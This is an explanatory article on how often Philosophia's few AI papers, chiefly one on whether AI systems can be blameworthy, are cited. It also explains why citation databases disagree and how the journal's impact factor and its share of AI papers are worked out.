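The paper on blameworthy AI had one recorded citation a year after *Philosophia* published it. It is one of only two papers in the journal's recent volumes that are clearly about AI. The papers by Veit and Pober and the symposium on Alter's book don't count as AI papers because they are about animals and people.

| Authors | Year | Title | Question | Open access | Citations in PhilPapers |
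|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altehenger, Menges and Schulte | 2024 | *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* | Can a machine itself be blameworthy for harm? | Yes | 1 (September 2025) |
| Đorđević and Ružić | 2024 | *The Analysis and Reexamination of Functionalism from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* | Does machine functionalism stand or fall with strong AI? | Not recorded | Not recorded |

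The citation count comes from PhilPapers, the main online index of philosophy, as shown on its open-access archive, PhilArchive. The functionalism paper's entry on X-MOL gives neither a citation count nor any indication of whether the paper is free to read, so there is no way to rank the two papers.

The paper by Altehenger and colleagues is "hybrid" open access, so anyone can read it for free, although the journal also sells subscriptions. The University of Konstanz keeps a copy in its repository, where it had 25 downloads. Free access presumably helped the paper find readers, but the paper didn't yet have many citations.

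The table includes a paper only if a publisher, library or index record names *Philosophia* as the journal and the paper's title or abstract shows that AI is its main subject. The records are fullest for 2024. The table can miss papers from 2026 and papers whose titles don't mention machines. Its coverage is weakest for the journal's first few decades, when philosophers were already arguing about whether computers could think.

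Four other papers are on related subjects. Zachary Biondi's *The Specter of Automation* (2023) is about automation more broadly. Alireza Mansouri's *The Moral Agent* (2024) appears on PhilArchive alongside papers about responsible machines, but it is mainly about Karl Popper's philosophy. In 2025 Philosophia announced an article on embodied cognition and Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of early AI, and another on the ethics of routine smartphone use. Counting all four would bring the total to only six papers in three years.

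### Why databases give different counts

A paper's *citation count* is the number of later works that a particular database records as citing it. Databases cover different works, so the same paper can have different correct counts on the same day.

Crossref is an organisation that registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly works. When publishers register an article, they can also submit its references, which Crossref links to the works they cite. Cambridge University Press uses this data to show readers which publications have cited its articles. Crossref covers every academic subject, but it misses a citation if the publisher didn't submit the references or if nobody could match the reference to a DOI.

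PhilPapers covers mainly philosophy, so it is more likely than Crossref to miss a citation in an engineering or medical journal. But it includes more kinds of writing. Its lists of citing works contain a doctoral dissertation from Gothenburg, entries in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and an article in a Finnish journal.

Google Scholar searches the web for anything that looks like scholarly work, including preprints, student theses and reports. Its counts are usually the highest of the three, but they contain more errors, such as two versions of a work being counted separately.

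PhilPapers can also list versions of the same paper separately. In September 2025, PhilArchive had two entries for Mark Coeckelbergh's *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence*. The entry for the version published online in 2021 had five citations and the entry for the 2023 journal issue had three, so anyone who checked only one could have got the wrong total.

Small differences in citation counts hardly matter for a paper with hundreds of citations, but a paper with one citation in one database could easily have two or three in another. Comparisons between papers therefore need to use counts from the same database, taken on similar dates.

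### Comparison with papers in other journals

Older papers have had more time to collect citations. A simple way to allow for this is to divide a paper's count by its age in years. For the *Philosophia* paper in September 2025, the calculation is:

1 citation ÷ (2025 − 2024) = 1 citation per year

The same PhilArchive page has counts for other papers on machines and responsibility. The table ranks a selection of them by citations per year.

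| Paper | Journal | Year | Citations | Citations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* | *Philosophy and Technology* | 2021 | 39 | 9.8 |
| Himmelreich and Köhler, *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering* | *Philosophy and Technology* | 2022 | 11 | 3.7 |
| D'Amato, *ChatGPT: towards AI subjectivity* | *AI and Society* | 2024 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Constantinescu and colleagues, *Blame It on the AI?* | *Philosophy and Technology* | 2021 | 8 | 2.0 |
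| Altehenger and colleagues, *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* | *Philosophia* | 2024 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Bernáth, *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?* | *Philosophy and Technology* | 2021 | 4 | 1.0 |

The *Philosophia* paper is near the bottom of this table with one citation, but that isn't unusual. Two other 2024 papers on the page, in *Social Epistemology* and the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, also had one each. Several had none, including Tsung-Hsing Ho's 2022 paper in *AI and Society* on the moral difference between humans and robots. The citation rate of a year-old paper is also very unstable, and one more citation would have doubled the *Philosophia* paper's rate.

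Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, has been cited much more often. It asks which AI systems are agents, and answers with a profile of several abilities, such as long-term planning and acting for reasons, instead of a simple yes or no. By October 2025 it had 13 citations on PhilArchive. Its official year of publication is 2025, so the calculation above would divide by zero. Philosophy papers often appear online long before the journal issue, and authors may share drafts even earlier, so some of those citations probably predate the issue. Even if the paper had been available for two years, it would have had 6.5 citations a year.

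Part of the reason may be that *The Philosophical Quarterly* is better known than *Philosophia*. The topic probably matters too. Anyone writing about whether AI systems can plan, choose or be responsible may need an account of agency, while fewer people need a theory of attributability blame. Two papers are too few to separate these explanations.

The closest comparison is *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, which Altehenger and Menges published about six months before the *Philosophia* paper. By October 2024, PhilArchive listed the *Philosophia* paper among the works citing the earlier one. This is a self-citation, which is normal when authors build on their own work but isn't evidence that anyone else has taken up the idea.

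The *Philosophia* paper's single citation could also be a self-citation, since PhilPapers doesn't count those separately. The total doesn't show whether the citing work discusses the paper's argument or only lists the paper in its references. One citation is also too few to show which kinds of journals tend to cite the paper.

A paper can be relevant to others' work and still have few citations. Formosa and colleagues' case against machine agency bears directly on one such paper, but they were writing only a few months after it came out and may not have seen it.

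### The journal's impact factor

The *impact factor* is an average for a whole journal. It is the number of citations received in one year by the journal's items from the two years before, divided by the number of its citable items from those two years. Suppose a journal published 120 papers in 2021 and 130 in 2022, and works that appeared in 2023 cited those papers 125 times. Its impact factor for 2023 would be:

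125 ÷ (120 + 130) = 0.5

The numbers in the example are invented, but the result matches *Philosophia*'s actual impact factor, which Springer's page for the journal listed as 0.5 for both 2022 and 2023. The five-year impact factor, which covers papers from a longer period, was also 0.5 in both years.

In August 2026, the website Journal Metrics gave *Philosophia* a score of 0.5. The site uses a formula similar to the impact factor's but takes its data from the open database OpenAlex, so the score isn't an official impact factor. It still suggests that the journal's average has changed little. The site places *Philosophia* in the second-highest quarter of philosophy journals, so 0.5 is a respectable score in this field. It would be very low in medicine, where researchers publish faster and cite more recent work.

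The impact factor leaves out citations that come after two years, which is a short time in philosophy. The citation site Rankless lists about 6,300 citations to 1,800 Philosophia papers over several decades, or 3.5 per paper. This is a different measure from a different database, but it shows how much an average can grow when later citations are included.

An average is also a poor guide to any one paper, because citations are very unevenly distributed. If one of a journal's ten papers gets five citations and the other nine get none, the average is 0.5, which doesn't match any of the ten. The impact factor therefore can't show whether the paper on blameworthy AI is good, or even whether people have read it.

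### How much of the journal is about AI

*Philosophia* occasionally publishes papers on AI. X-MOL lists 52 of the journal's papers dated from 19 January to 18 September 2024, and only one, the paper on functionalism, is mainly about AI. None of the 28 titles in the first issue of 2025 mentions AI.

The share for a full year is harder to calculate because the journal's output is uneven. At X-MOL's rate, the journal would have published about 78 papers in 2024. Five issues the size of the first one in 2025 would contain 140 items, though some would be editorials and short symposium pieces. With two AI papers in 2024, the share would be between 1.4% and 2.6%. If the list is missing one or two AI papers, the share could be up to double that, but AI would still be a small part of the journal.

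None of the special issue or symposium titles in Philosophia's *Volumes and issues*, which runs to the second issue of 2024, is about AI. The journal has devoted special sections to moods, forgiveness, religious fundamentalism, wild animal suffering and the ethics of species extinction. Later in 2024 it published a special issue on what makes some concepts more natural than others, and a symposium on Philip Kitcher's book about the use of philosophy. A themed issue on AI would probably change the journal's share more than anything else, since it could bring in more papers on the subject at once than the two from 2024.

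Philosophers can publish such work in many other places. In October 2025, PhilArchive's category on the moral status of artificial systems had 646 entries. The newest papers listed came from both specialist journals, such as *AI and Ethics*, and general ones, including *Inquiry*, the *American Philosophical Quarterly* and the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*, which published Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's *AI wellbeing*.
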